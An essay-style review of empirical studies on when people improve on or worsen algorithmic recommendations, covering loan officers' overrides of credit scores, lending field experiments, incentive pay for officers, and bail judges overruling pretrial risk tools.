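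The German and Spanish results are compatible. Officers who override selectively can pick the safer applicants among those the score would reject, but officers who approve four in five of them are doing little selection. Spain's housing market also crashed after the loans were made, which probably hit mortgages with small down payments especially hard.

### Would a model have lent better?

Two studies estimated what Chinese lenders would have earned if a model had set the size of each loan, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Why Hire Loan Officers?*, a 2014 paper that Wang summarises, used data on about 32,000 borrowers from a large lender that made unsecured loans to households and small businesses. The lender assigned applications to officers at random and fixed the interest rate, most often at 48% a year. Officers read the whole file, including credit scores, references and photographs,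 and then decided how much to lend.

Wang compared the officers' results with those of an algorithm that used more than 700 recorded facts about each borrower. The average officer earned the lender just over $35 more per loan than the algorithm would have, and was paid about $11 per loan. Some officers did worse than the algorithm.

Liu (2020) found the opposite in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, a draft of an article published in 2022. The data covered more than 30,000 loans that a large lender to small businesses made between 2011 and 2015. This lender also assigned borrowers to loan officers at random and charged everyone about the same rate, so the officers' main decision was again the size of the loan. They had no automated score to consult or override.

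Liu trained a model on some of the loans and tested it on the rest. To keep the comparison realistic, Liu limited the model to the loan sizes that officers had granted each month, reassigning the largest to the borrowers the model rated safest without giving anyone more than they had asked for. Liu estimates that this would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

The officers did worse partly because they used too little of the information in front of them. Liu found 147 variables that helped predict repayment, but the officers' decisions reflected only 25 to 56. They also tended to weigh each fact separately and miss combinations, such as education mattering more in one industry than in another. And they overreacted to striking bad news, such as a large drop in cash flow, by cutting loans more than the added risk justified. Such news was a real warning sign, present for 28.1% of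 borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't.

Yet these officers also had information that the model lacked. They could phone borrowers, relatives and co-workers, and look at photographs of the business. To isolate the effect of this soft information, Liu built a model of each officer that predicted the officer's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The difference between the actual and predicted loan sizes reflected soft information, along with noise such as the officer's mood. This difference predicted repayment well, and the officers whose decisions differed most from the predictions had lower default rates.

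The officers could therefore perform worse than the model overall and still have useful information to add, like Grove and Meehl's expert who notices a broken leg. It might be best for the model to weigh the recorded facts and for officers to contribute what they learn on the phone. Liu's data cannot show whether officers would keep to that role if they could see a score.

The two studies may disagree partly because Wang's algorithm wasn't flexible enough to beat the officers. Liu's evidence that combinations of facts mattered makes this a serious possibility. Wang argues that a better algorithm probably wouldn't have beaten them either, because the one in the study had the unfair advantage of being fitted to the same repayments on which it was judged. But that advantage only guarantees a good result among algorithms of the same form, so a more flexible one might do better without it. The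 lenders had different prices and customers, too. Both estimates also depend on how borrowers would have repaid loans of a different size, which no lender's records show.

### Officers with the final say over an AI system

At a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province, officers made the lending decisions until 2020 and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to work with the AI. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this combined arrangement in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The company made the change partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, which limited how much it could charge risky borrowers. It was also competing for a wider range of businesses, for which soft information presumably mattered more.

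The AI system is a machine-learning model that uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or rejection and suggests an amount, interest rate and length for the loan, even when it recommends rejection. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers at one company approved in 2024. The officers approved 61% of these loans against the AI's recommendation to reject them. They also set more generous terms than the AI did.

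| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimate) | 13,153 |

By this estimate, the officers earned the company 1,044 yuan more per loan, or about 9%. They did this by granting credit limits 27% higher, so profit rose by much less than the credit on offer. The profit figures don't deduct the cost of the officers' time. On about 43% of the loans, the officers' terms earned less than the AI's terms were estimated to earn.

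The weak point is the estimate of what each borrower would have paid under the AI's terms. The researchers know only what she paid under the officer's terms, so they assume that she would have borrowed less in proportion to the AI's lower limit, and that she would have repaid or defaulted just as she did in reality.

In the paper's example, whether the officer's override raised profit depends on how much the borrower would have taken under the AI's terms. The AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took 100,000, and the company made 5,933. The paper assumes she would have borrowed only 50,000 under the AI, because its limit was half the officer's. The profit would then have been 3,491, so the officer appears to have added 2,442. But the AI's limit would have covered the full 100,000. If she had borrowed that much at the AI's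 higher rate, the profit would have been 6,982, and the officer's terms would have reduced it by 1,049.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that borrowing rose by about 0.9 yuan for each extra yuan of credit limit. That pattern may partly reflect officers giving higher limits to people who wanted to borrow more. The researchers also tried the alternative assumption when examining what made officers do better or worse, and most of the effects became weaker, but they did not report the average profit under that assumption.

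The assumption about default is even more important. Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects that the paper assumes the AI's recommendations contain no extra information about default risk, although the AI is partly meant to assess risk. If an officer doubles a loan and the larger debt causes the borrower to default, the estimate misses the officer's mistake, because it assumes that she would have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan too. The estimate can also penalise good decisions. When an officer prevents a default by cutting a loan, it assumes that the borrower would have repaid the larger loan as well, and counts the lost interest against the officer. Officers may therefore have been sensibly cautious on some of the 43% of loans where they seemed to lose money.

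The problem is worst for the loans that the AI recommended rejecting. The authors assume that the company would otherwise have lent the money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate, and that those borrowers would have repaid just as the actual borrower did. The comparison therefore leaves out any benefit from the AI steering money away from bad risks. Even so, the loans approved against the AI's advice earned less than those that both the AI and the officer approved. After adjusting for loan amount, rate and length, the authors found no link between overriding a rejection and added profit.

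Another bias may work against the officers. A borrower offered the AI's smaller and more expensive loan might have gone to a competitor, in which case the company would have earned nothing. Chen and colleagues note that officers may have considered competition when they set lower rates.

Actual losses would be a better test, but there were too few to study. The company pursues late payers hard, sometimes by suing them or contacting their relatives, and China has no personal bankruptcy, so the company usually recovers at least the sum it lent. But about 16% of the loans in the sample had a payment at least ten days late. Liu suggests using these late payments to test whether borrowers paid late more often when officers had departed further from the AI's terms, which wouldn't require a guess about the AI's profit.

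The data leave out the company's refusals, because Chinese privacy law bars it from keeping information on rejected applicants. The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject a loan the AI has approved. Liu asks for the actual numbers, and says that a share below 5% would be of little concern but 20 to 30% would call for more caution.

Together, these problems make the average gain of 1,044 yuan weak evidence that the officers beat the AI. The study is more useful for what it suggests about when officers do better or worse, although those results rely on the same profit estimate.

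### Soft information, personal ties, targets and fatigue

Chen and colleagues compared the profit officers added across twelve circumstances, eight of which are shown in the table. Each figure is the difference in added profit from other loans, in percentage points of the amount borrowed, so −1.57 means the officer added 1.57 yuan less per 100 yuan borrowed.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
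|---|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Sales staff worked in a remote region | 12.6% | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.32 | −1.72 |
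| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 25.6% | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Officers did better when their notes contained soft information. One wrote that a borrower's son strongly supported the family business and might help repay the loan. Another reported that a legal dispute would probably end within two months. An AI system given only the lawsuit or the dip in cash flow could easily overestimate the risk. But Liu warns that the benefit may look larger than it is. Officers probably approved doubtful applicants when they heard something encouraging and refused them when they didn't, and only the approved loans are in the data.

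Officers added less profit, however, on loans to people from their own province, perhaps because that tie made them more lenient. They also did worse on applications from remote regions. The company's sales staff collect information from applicants, and officers are supposed to visit the staff to check that they don't misrepresent anyone. Chen and colleagues suspect that officers made fewer of these visits to distant provinces.

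The company showed each officer's approvals on a large screen in a meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind their targets added less profit. This fits an experiment in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), where default rates rose by 24% when a bank paid its officers by loan volume.

The authors interpret two other patterns as signs of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. First, officers added less profit when the borrower had loans from other lenders. The authors think officers should have deferred to the AI more in these cases, because it should be particularly good at complicated cases and the company's software flagged them. Second, officers did worse when they asked for documents the AI had already processed. Both measures of aversion are indirect. For example, an officer might ask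 for a bank statement because something in the interview sounded wrong.

The measure of fatigue was whether a loan was approved around a public holiday or at the busiest times of day, from 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m. Officers added less profit on these loans, but the effects were fairly small.

From 1 July 2024 the company judged its officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous twelve months. Before then it had no formal policy, and the number of loans approved was a key measure. After the change, notes about family support became a better guide to added profit, and the penalties for personal ties and remote regions shrank. But being behind colleagues, algorithm aversion and fatigue all appeared to do more damage, possibly because officers who were now responsible for bad loans trusted their own judgement more than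 the AI's.

The new policy may not have caused all of this. At about the same time, the company separated the lending department from the department that found customers, which could also have made officers less lenient. The policy applied to everyone, so there is no comparison group. The analysis also had to leave out loans that borrowers still owed money on, and it included far fewer loans from the second half of the year than from the first.

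These twelve circumstances, together with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explained only about 3% of the variation in added profit. A manager could not use them to predict whether a particular override would add profit.

### Changes to companies' ratings

Few published studies test whether analysts make companies' risk grades more accurate by changing them, partly because companies rarely default. In *Managers Versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) had 37,449 ratings of 4,414 companies from a large US commercial bank but only 359 defaults. They decided to study whether a model could predict the managers' changes rather than whether the changes were accurate.

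The bank's scorecard gave each company a grade from 1 (safest) to 15, and a manager could then change it. Managers changed grades often, usually towards higher risk, and in some cases moved a company from 7 to 13. Machine-learning models reproduced the managers' decisions with more than 95% accuracy. The models relied mainly on financial data and gave less weight to qualitative factors such as the quality of the company's management.

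If a model can predict managers' changes this well from data the bank already holds, most of the changes probably don't depend on private knowledge. The bank could build the predictable ones into its scorecard, as the ECB recommends when overrides keep happening for the same reason. But it should first check them against defaults, because a model trained on the decisions of managers who are too harsh on restaurants will be too harsh on them too. The researchers also found that some of the differences depended on which manager rated the company, which suggests that similar companies could receive different grades.

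The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a study of nine Swiss banks by Brown and colleagues, which Filomeni and colleagues summarise. Loan officers at these banks could adjust their qualitative assessment of a company or override its rating. They tended to cancel out sudden changes in the rating, whether good or bad. Their adjustments were largely unrelated to how the loans later performed, and were more common at banks that used ratings to set interest rates. The officers seem to have been protecting clients from interest rate changes more than correcting the model's estimate of risk. But defaults are rare, so a weak link between the adjustments and later loan performance would be hard to detect.

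Filomeni and colleagues' study of a large European bank shows that a count of overrides can miss much of the judgement that goes into a rating. Loan officers' answers to a fixed questionnaire about a company fed into its rating, and officers could also propose an override, with written reasons, to a unit at headquarters. Officers in branches far from headquarters gave more favourable answers but were less likely to propose overrides. The researchers think these officers were inflating ratings through the questionnaire, where nobody at headquarters would review their work. Under the ECB's definition, the answers are ordinary inputs, so any such inflation would not appear in the bank's override rate.

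Other researchers have found similar behaviour. Filomeni and colleagues also describe a study of six Swiss banks, in which officers whose ratings needed a manager's approval tended more to raise their qualitative assessments than to propose overrides, especially if the manager had previously lowered their ratings. In two studies of a European bank, officers entered an applicant's details several times to improve the chance of approval. Reynal-Querol and Montalvo saw little of this in Spain, where officers could overrule the system openly and knew that it recorded every keystroke. If a bank restricts overrides, its staff may therefore change the inputs instead, which a backtest of recorded overrides would not detect.

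## Lending experiments that changed how much say people had

Bank records show how loan officers used their discretion, but lenders that allow a lot of discretion may differ from other lenders in ways that affect repayment, such as how well they know their customers. An experiment avoids this problem by giving some people more say than others and comparing the loans that follow. If people are assigned at random, any difference too large to be luck should come from the discretion itself.

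### A slider for adjusting credit lines

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested extra discretion on 428 trade creditors, companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. These suppliers belonged to Credit2B, a platform that scores business customers from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to pay on time. It uses a machine-learning model called a neural network and turns each score into a recommended credit line, the most that the customer should owe. The loans carry no interest and usually differ only in size, so the researchers could use a single number to measure how far a supplier departed from the recommendation.

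At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider on each customer's page. The slider started at the recommended credit line, and an email told suppliers to move it up or down if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers already had some discretion, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Before the slider appeared, their loans differed from the recommended lines by about 51% on average. But some required staff to follow the recommendation or ask a manager before departing from it, and most used Credit2B's report as paperwork for approving loans. Moving the slider changed the report, so staff could use their own judgement and still have the right paperwork. After the launch, the gap between loans and recommendations grew by about 18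 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among the rest.

Suppliers with the slider raised credit a lot for a few customers and cut it slightly for many others, without lending more in total. This moved credit from customers with the highest scores to those with lower ones. The table shows how these suppliers' customers' payments and credit scores changed over the next two months, compared with customers of suppliers without the slider. A payment counts as late if the customer was up to date one month and 1 to 30 days behind the next. The credit scores come from Experian, a credit bureau that does not use Credit2B's lending data.

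| Customers | Late payment | Credit score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13% | +2.8 |
| Private companies without social media | −18% | +3.9 |
| Private companies with social media | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Publicly traded companies | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Companies with many suppliers | +25% | no clear difference |

The clearest benefit was among companies that had no public accounts and no page on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. These companies made up only about 11% of the private-company loan records in one of the study's tests. Costello and colleagues suggest that lending models now use informal public information, so people have an advantage only where almost no such information exists. But companies with a social media page may also be larger or better established, so the page itself may matter less than it seems.

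There is some evidence that suppliers used private information. They had written a comment about 18% of the customers whose loans departed most from the recommendation, compared with 6% of the others. One comment reads "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer", which is similar to Meehl's broken-leg example.

Extra discretion did not reduce risk among customers with many suppliers, the group for whose business competition was strongest. Late payment in this group rose by 25%, though a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Loans to these customers also became slightly more likely to go to a collection agency. The paper reports that orders grew by 68% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it, so suppliers may have accepted the risk to win business.

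That figure is very uncertain. The study's estimate, made on a logarithmic scale, implies that orders nearly doubled, but the margin of error runs from a 4% increase to an increase of about 270%. Some of the orders were customers' own projections. The data give only a total for each supplier, so it isn't clear whether the contested customers placed the extra orders. The suppliers may have been sensible to accept more risk in exchange for more sales, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

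The main result also needs caution. Costello and colleagues weighted each customer based on its share of the supplier's lending in December, then measured how payments and scores changed in January and February. By December, suppliers with the slider had already moved credit towards customers with lower scores, who had more room to improve. Some of the improvement may therefore be an ordinary rebound, as when a customer has one bad month and then pays normally. The result shows that the customers whom suppliers favoured did better afterwards, which is consistent with suppliers having useful private information. It doesn't show that suppliers with the slider ended up with fewer late payments than those without it.

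Two months is also a short time to judge credit risk. Credit2B did not save the slider's settings, so the researchers had to infer its use from the loans. They had not registered in advance which types of customer they would compare, which makes chance findings more likely. They later used a machine-learning method to find the most important groups, and it picked out similar ones. But that check identified where suppliers departed most from the recommendation, not where the departures worked. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

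### Showing people the algorithm's reasons

An evaluator who can see why an algorithm recommends refusing an applicant can check whether the reasons make sense. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested this in a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators made their own decision, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some had limited information about the applicant and others had a lot. Within each group, only some evaluators also saw the algorithm's reasons.

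In all four conditions, the final decisions were better than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone. The researchers counted both correct approvals and correct refusals, so evaluators could not do well just by becoming stricter. But the evaluators had to form their own opinion before they saw the recommendation. The result may not apply to lenders that show officers the score first, because those officers may think less carefully about the case.

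The evaluators helped by overruling the algorithm in a fairly small number of cases. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. Overruling it too often made decisions worse.

Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 150 wrong. If evaluators overrule it 60 times and are right 40 times, they correct 40 mistakes and add 20, which reduces the total number of mistakes to 130. If they overrule it 200 times and are right 90 times, they correct 90 mistakes but add 110, which raises the total to 170. In the second case, they correct more than twice as many of the algorithm's mistakes but still do worse than the algorithm alone.

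Evaluators were better at choosing when to disagree if the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors it highlighted. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant while highlighting a high income and a long record of paying on time. An evaluator needs no private information to suspect a mistake there. General differences between how people and the algorithm assessed applicants led to more disagreement but not to better decisions. An evaluator who weighs the same facts differently therefore has little reason to trust her own view over the algorithm's.

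Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working with it when they had a lot of information, and reduced the benefit when they had little. According to Lu, evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose their disagreements better. The collaboration mainly reduced wrongful refusals, through well-chosen loosening overrides, and did not significantly increase approvals of people who went on to default.

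Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with a large microloan company. Evaluators could not improve on the machine when they had only extensive information or only explanations. When they had both, they achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone.

Besides the lower default rate, Lu and Zhang found that predictions became more accurate and that gaps between men and women shrank. The default rate alone doesn't prove better judgement, since evaluators could lower it by refusing more people. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider their first impressions. Evaluators noticed new facts about an applicant and connected them with facts they had overlooked, which sometimes led them to correct the machine's mistakes.

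The two experiments differ on whether people can help without explanations. In the first, people improved on the algorithm in every condition. In the second, they did so only when they had both explanations and plenty of information. Both experiments suggest that explanations are most useful to people who have enough information to check them. An evaluator with little information may be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Lu and Zhang worked on both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

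Lenders could also tell staff which facts an algorithm uses, without explaining each recommendation. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked.

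A loan officer with this habit would adjust the algorithm's estimate too little in some cases and too much in others. Suppose the algorithm gives an applicant a 10% risk of default, the officer would have said 30%, and she always settles halfway, at 20%. That is probably too low if her estimate reflects news that the applicant has just lost his job, and probably too high if she has only read the same file as the algorithm. In the experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could better judge when their own information justified departing from its estimate.

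Telling people that they are in charge can also change how they use an algorithm. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of Lu's research, describes a microlending experiment that presented evaluators as the main authority over each decision. These evaluators considered the information more deeply and were more selective about using the AI's recommendations. Their decisions were no worse as a result, though this doesn't show that they improved.

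### Human review of interest rates

Reviewers can also raise a loan's interest rate instead of refusing it, which leaves a repayment record to study. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) examines such increases at LendingClub, a large US peer-to-peer lending platform. An algorithm assigned each borrower an interest rate, and people then reviewed some of the applications.

Woo and colleagues used data from 2007 to 2020 to compare borrowers who had identical recorded credit profiles but differed in whether they had been through human review. The reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher rates. The increases helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate. On this evidence, the reviewers recognised risk that the algorithm's rate did not reflect.

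The conclusion depends on how LendingClub chose borrowers for review. Woo and colleagues say that it picked some at random, even when it had no need to review them, which implies that it reviewed others for a reason. If the comparison includes both groups, some of the reviewed borrowers may have been riskier from the start in ways that matching on recorded facts would not account for. A comparison limited to borrowers picked at random would be much more convincing.

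Higher rates might also cause defaults by making loans harder to repay. In that case, reviewers' rate increases would predict default even if reviewers had no insight into borrowers' risk. To separate the two explanations, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding. They reasoned that the shock changed interest rates for reasons unrelated to any borrower's risk, so they could use it to measure the effect of a higher rate by itself. They conclude that the reviewers' increases mainly reflected risk that was already there.

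This method works only if the shock affected defaults through interest rates alone. If it also changed who borrowed, for example because people with better options went to other lenders, the estimate would combine that effect with the effect of the rates. The conclusion that the increases "primarily" reflect existing risk is also consistent with the higher rates having caused some defaults.

Even if both assumptions hold, the reviewers may have charged too much. A reviewer who raised every rate by twice what the extra risk justified would still be good at predicting who defaults. Woo and colleagues think reviewers raised rates partly as a precaution, because reviewers lost more by underestimating risk than by overestimating it. They also think reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. But reviewers can also find new facts, such as a payslip that doesn't match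 the stated income, and their advantage may have come partly from those.

### Underwriters against a machine

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) used an experiment that randomly assigned car loan applications either to human underwriters, who assess applications and decide on loans, or to an automated system. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. If 100 of every 1,000 loans made by people had defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 made by the system would have.

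People and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the system's advantage must have come from riskier or more complex loans.

This experiment compared two ways of making the whole decision, so it did not test overrides. Like Grove and Meehl's expert, underwriters who do worse than the algorithm overall might still improve on it with a few well-chosen overrides. But the result suggests that they could choose the wrong loans to override. Staff probably feel the greatest need for human judgement on complex loans, and people seem to have done worst on those.

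This finding is compatible with the slider experiment, in which people helped with the companies that were hardest to assess. Companies can be hard to assess for different reasons. When a company publishes almost nothing, a supplier who knows its owner can contribute a fact that the model lacks. A complex loan may instead be hard to assess because many recorded facts must be weighed together, which algorithms tend to do better than people. In Liu's study of Chinese lenders, loan officers likewise missed combinations of facts but had useful information from phone calls.

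A bank may still want people involved for reasons other than accuracy. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran an experiment on investment advice with a large European savings bank. Human involvement did not lower the quality of the AI's advice, and it made customers more willing to follow that advice, especially on riskier investments. The benefit came from greater trust rather than better advice, so a backtest that measured only the quality of the decisions would miss it.

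### Paying officers by volume

Agarwal and Ben-David studied an experiment in which one of the largest banks in the United States changed the pay, but not the authority, of officers who made small-business loans in New England. The officers had considerable freedom over approvals and terms. They could also adjust an applicant's internal score if they thought the business deserved credit, as long as they justified the change.

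The officers had always received a fixed salary. In January 2005 the bank cut the salaries of about half of them to 80% of the old level and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly officers reached decisions. Officers were ineligible for the bonus if a later review found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

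A merger had left the bank with two computer systems for managing staff, and the bank introduced the bonus only for officers in one of them, so the bonus was not randomly assigned. The comparison is still fairly reliable because Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the two groups' applications or loans in 2004. It covers more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers.

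The bank wanted officers to find new business, but they did not bring in more or better applications. Instead, they approved more of the applications they already had. They made about 31% more loans, and the average loan was about 15% larger. About 17% of their approved loans were for more than the applicant had requested, compared with about 3.5% for officers on a fixed salary.

As a result, 5.2% of their loans were at least 90 days late within a year, compared with 4.2% for the others, which is the 24% increase in defaults mentioned earlier. For every 100 loans that officers would have made before, they now made 131, and the number of defaults rose from 4.2 to about 6.8. By a rough calculation, if nothing else had changed, the 31 extra loans would have had a default rate of about 8%, twice the usual rate. The true rate for the extra borrowers may be lower, because larger loans probably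 caused some of the additional defaults.

Borrowers approved under the new pay scheme had credit scores as good as those of other borrowers, and the risk predicted from their files was no higher, so the bank could not have seen the problem in its recorded data. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that officers had stopped acting on unfavourable soft information. The researchers could not observe that information directly, but officers' own risk ratings, which partly reflect it, had much less influence on approvals under the new scheme.

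Paying officers by volume also made defaults harder to predict. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a model to the bank's 2004 loans, as a stand-in for its own credit model. The model predicted defaults in 2005 on loans from officers on a fixed salary, but not on loans from officers paid by volume. It failed mainly on loans that were unusually large or exceeded the applicant's request, and still worked for loans of normal size. The 2004 data had few such large loans, so the model had little basis for predicting their outcomes.

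A bank that backtested its model after such a change would see the model failing and might give officers more freedom to overrule it, even though the officers' decisions had caused the failure. To avoid this mistake, the bank would have to test the model separately on loans of the kind it was built for.

Officers responded differently to the bonus. Those with longer service approved more applications and made larger loans than newer colleagues on the same pay. Men lent about 7% more per loan than women and approved slightly more applications. Similarly, male officers in Spain overrode negative recommendations more often.

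The bank's risk managers checked the results every month. At the start of 2006 they reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank put everyone back on a fixed salary. Agarwal and Ben-David also cite an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper with loan officers at an Indian bank. Rewarding volume there also led to more approvals and worse loans, so the American result was probably not unique to one bank.

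### Where the experiments agree

The experiments differ on whether people need information that the algorithm lacks. Suppliers with the slider improved their results mainly where public information was scarce. The microloan evaluators seem to have improved theirs by checking the algorithm's reasons against the applicant's file. In car lending, people who had to make the whole decision did worse than the algorithm. One explanation that fits all three results is that people are better at noticing when a recommendation looks wrong than at making the whole decision themselves.

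The findings are more consistent on how often people should step in. In the slider and microloan experiments, people improved results only in some cases or under some conditions, and in *The Power of Disagreement* frequent overruling did harm. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports a similar result from an experiment outside lending, in which a US car parts chain raised its profits by 4.92% on average when it let people adjust the forecasts behind its stock orders. The benefit was greatest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

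Lenders can recognise some of these cases before making a loan, such as when a company has published almost nothing or an algorithm's reasons don't fit together. They could allow overrides then and restrict them elsewhere. It is a reasonable guess that such a rule would help, but none of these experiments tested one.

Across the experiments, people's aims also affected how they used discretion. Suppliers took more risk on customers they were competing for, and officers paid by volume approved loans they would otherwise have refused. LendingClub's reviewers may have erred in the other direction by charging extra as a precaution. In the 2026 study of a Chinese small-business lender, Chen and colleagues found that officers who had fallen behind on approvals added less profit. A lender deciding how much discretion to allow therefore needs to consider what its officers gain from approving a loan,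 as well as what they know about the borrower.

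## Overrides in courts, child protection and hiring

Loan officers sometimes improved on a score but tended to do harm when they overruled it often. Judges and hiring managers show much the same pattern when the score works as designed. But people who add little to a working score may still prevent harm when it fails, for instance because a software fault feeds it wrong data. The best evidence on this comes from a child protection hotline.

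### Bail judges and a working score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. Many courts give the judge a tool that scores the defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest while the case is pending. An override is loosening if the judge releases someone the tool recommends detaining, and tightening if the judge detains someone it recommends releasing.

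*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool added up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of those defendants. They also detained 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing, counting as detained those who could not pay bail.

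These judges' decisions are easier to evaluate than a bank's because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, while a bank may have several reasons to approve an applicant below its cut-off. The court's rota also assigned defendants to judges almost at random, given when and where the arrest took place. This helps with the selective labels problem because lenient judges release some of the people whom strict judges would detain, which makes it possible to observe how such people behave.

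The researchers took all defendants whose scores were at or below a given level. For each judge, they calculated the share of these defendants the judge released and the share of those released who later committed misconduct. They plotted the two rates for each judge, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there is an estimate of the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone with those scores. The researchers repeated this for different score levels to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.

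They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, but ranks defendants by risk in the same order, would match the algorithm exactly. Any difference therefore reflects how well the judge ranks defendants by risk.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number to release. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had drawn names at random.

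Published averages show that judges released 83% of defendants and that 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If all defendants had been released, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. By a rough calculation, about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so judges were detaining people who were safer on average than those they released.

The finding about random choice is much less certain than the finding about the algorithm. Its margin of error is about 28 percentage points, compared with 12 for the 90% figure. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges might have had a different aim, such as preventing serious crimes. When the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

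The study has no data on lenders, and its judges had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant. The officers at the Chinese small-business lender, by contrast, talked to each applicant for about half an hour. The results therefore apply best to overrides that staff make quickly from a file.

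### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, and luck doesn't seem to explain their results. The researchers used each judge's earlier cases to predict how the judge would do in later ones. Judges predicted to be one percentage point worse than the algorithm turned out to be about 0.7 points worse on average.

To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers put judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm in one group and everyone else in another. The second group is broader than the top 10% because it also includes judges whose results were uncertain.

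The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at the same scores and for defendants with similar records. The groups also had similar experience and political affiliations. The only difference in background was that former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. The comparison covered about eight traits, so one such difference could easily arise by chance.

The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts outside the score. The researchers predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone, as Liu did with loan officers. The better judges got better results than the predicted decisions would have, which suggests that they knew something useful, and the weaker judges got worse results. Part of this contrast comes from the method, however, because the researchers had sorted the judges by their results, which were partly due to luck.

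The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release defendants who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were also more willing to release people whose files contained real warning signs. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

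To identify its better judges, a court would have had to track the results of each judge's decisions, because it could not have picked them out by their CVs or override rates. A bank that wants to give its best officers more discretion probably has to do the same.

Public pressure changed how often judges overrode the tool but did not make them better at deciding when to override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Defendants' misconduct barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

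### Trials that gave or withheld the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores defendants on their age and eight facts about their criminal history, then recommends either cash bail or release without it. The judge saw the tool's output in a randomly selected set of cases. The interim results cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

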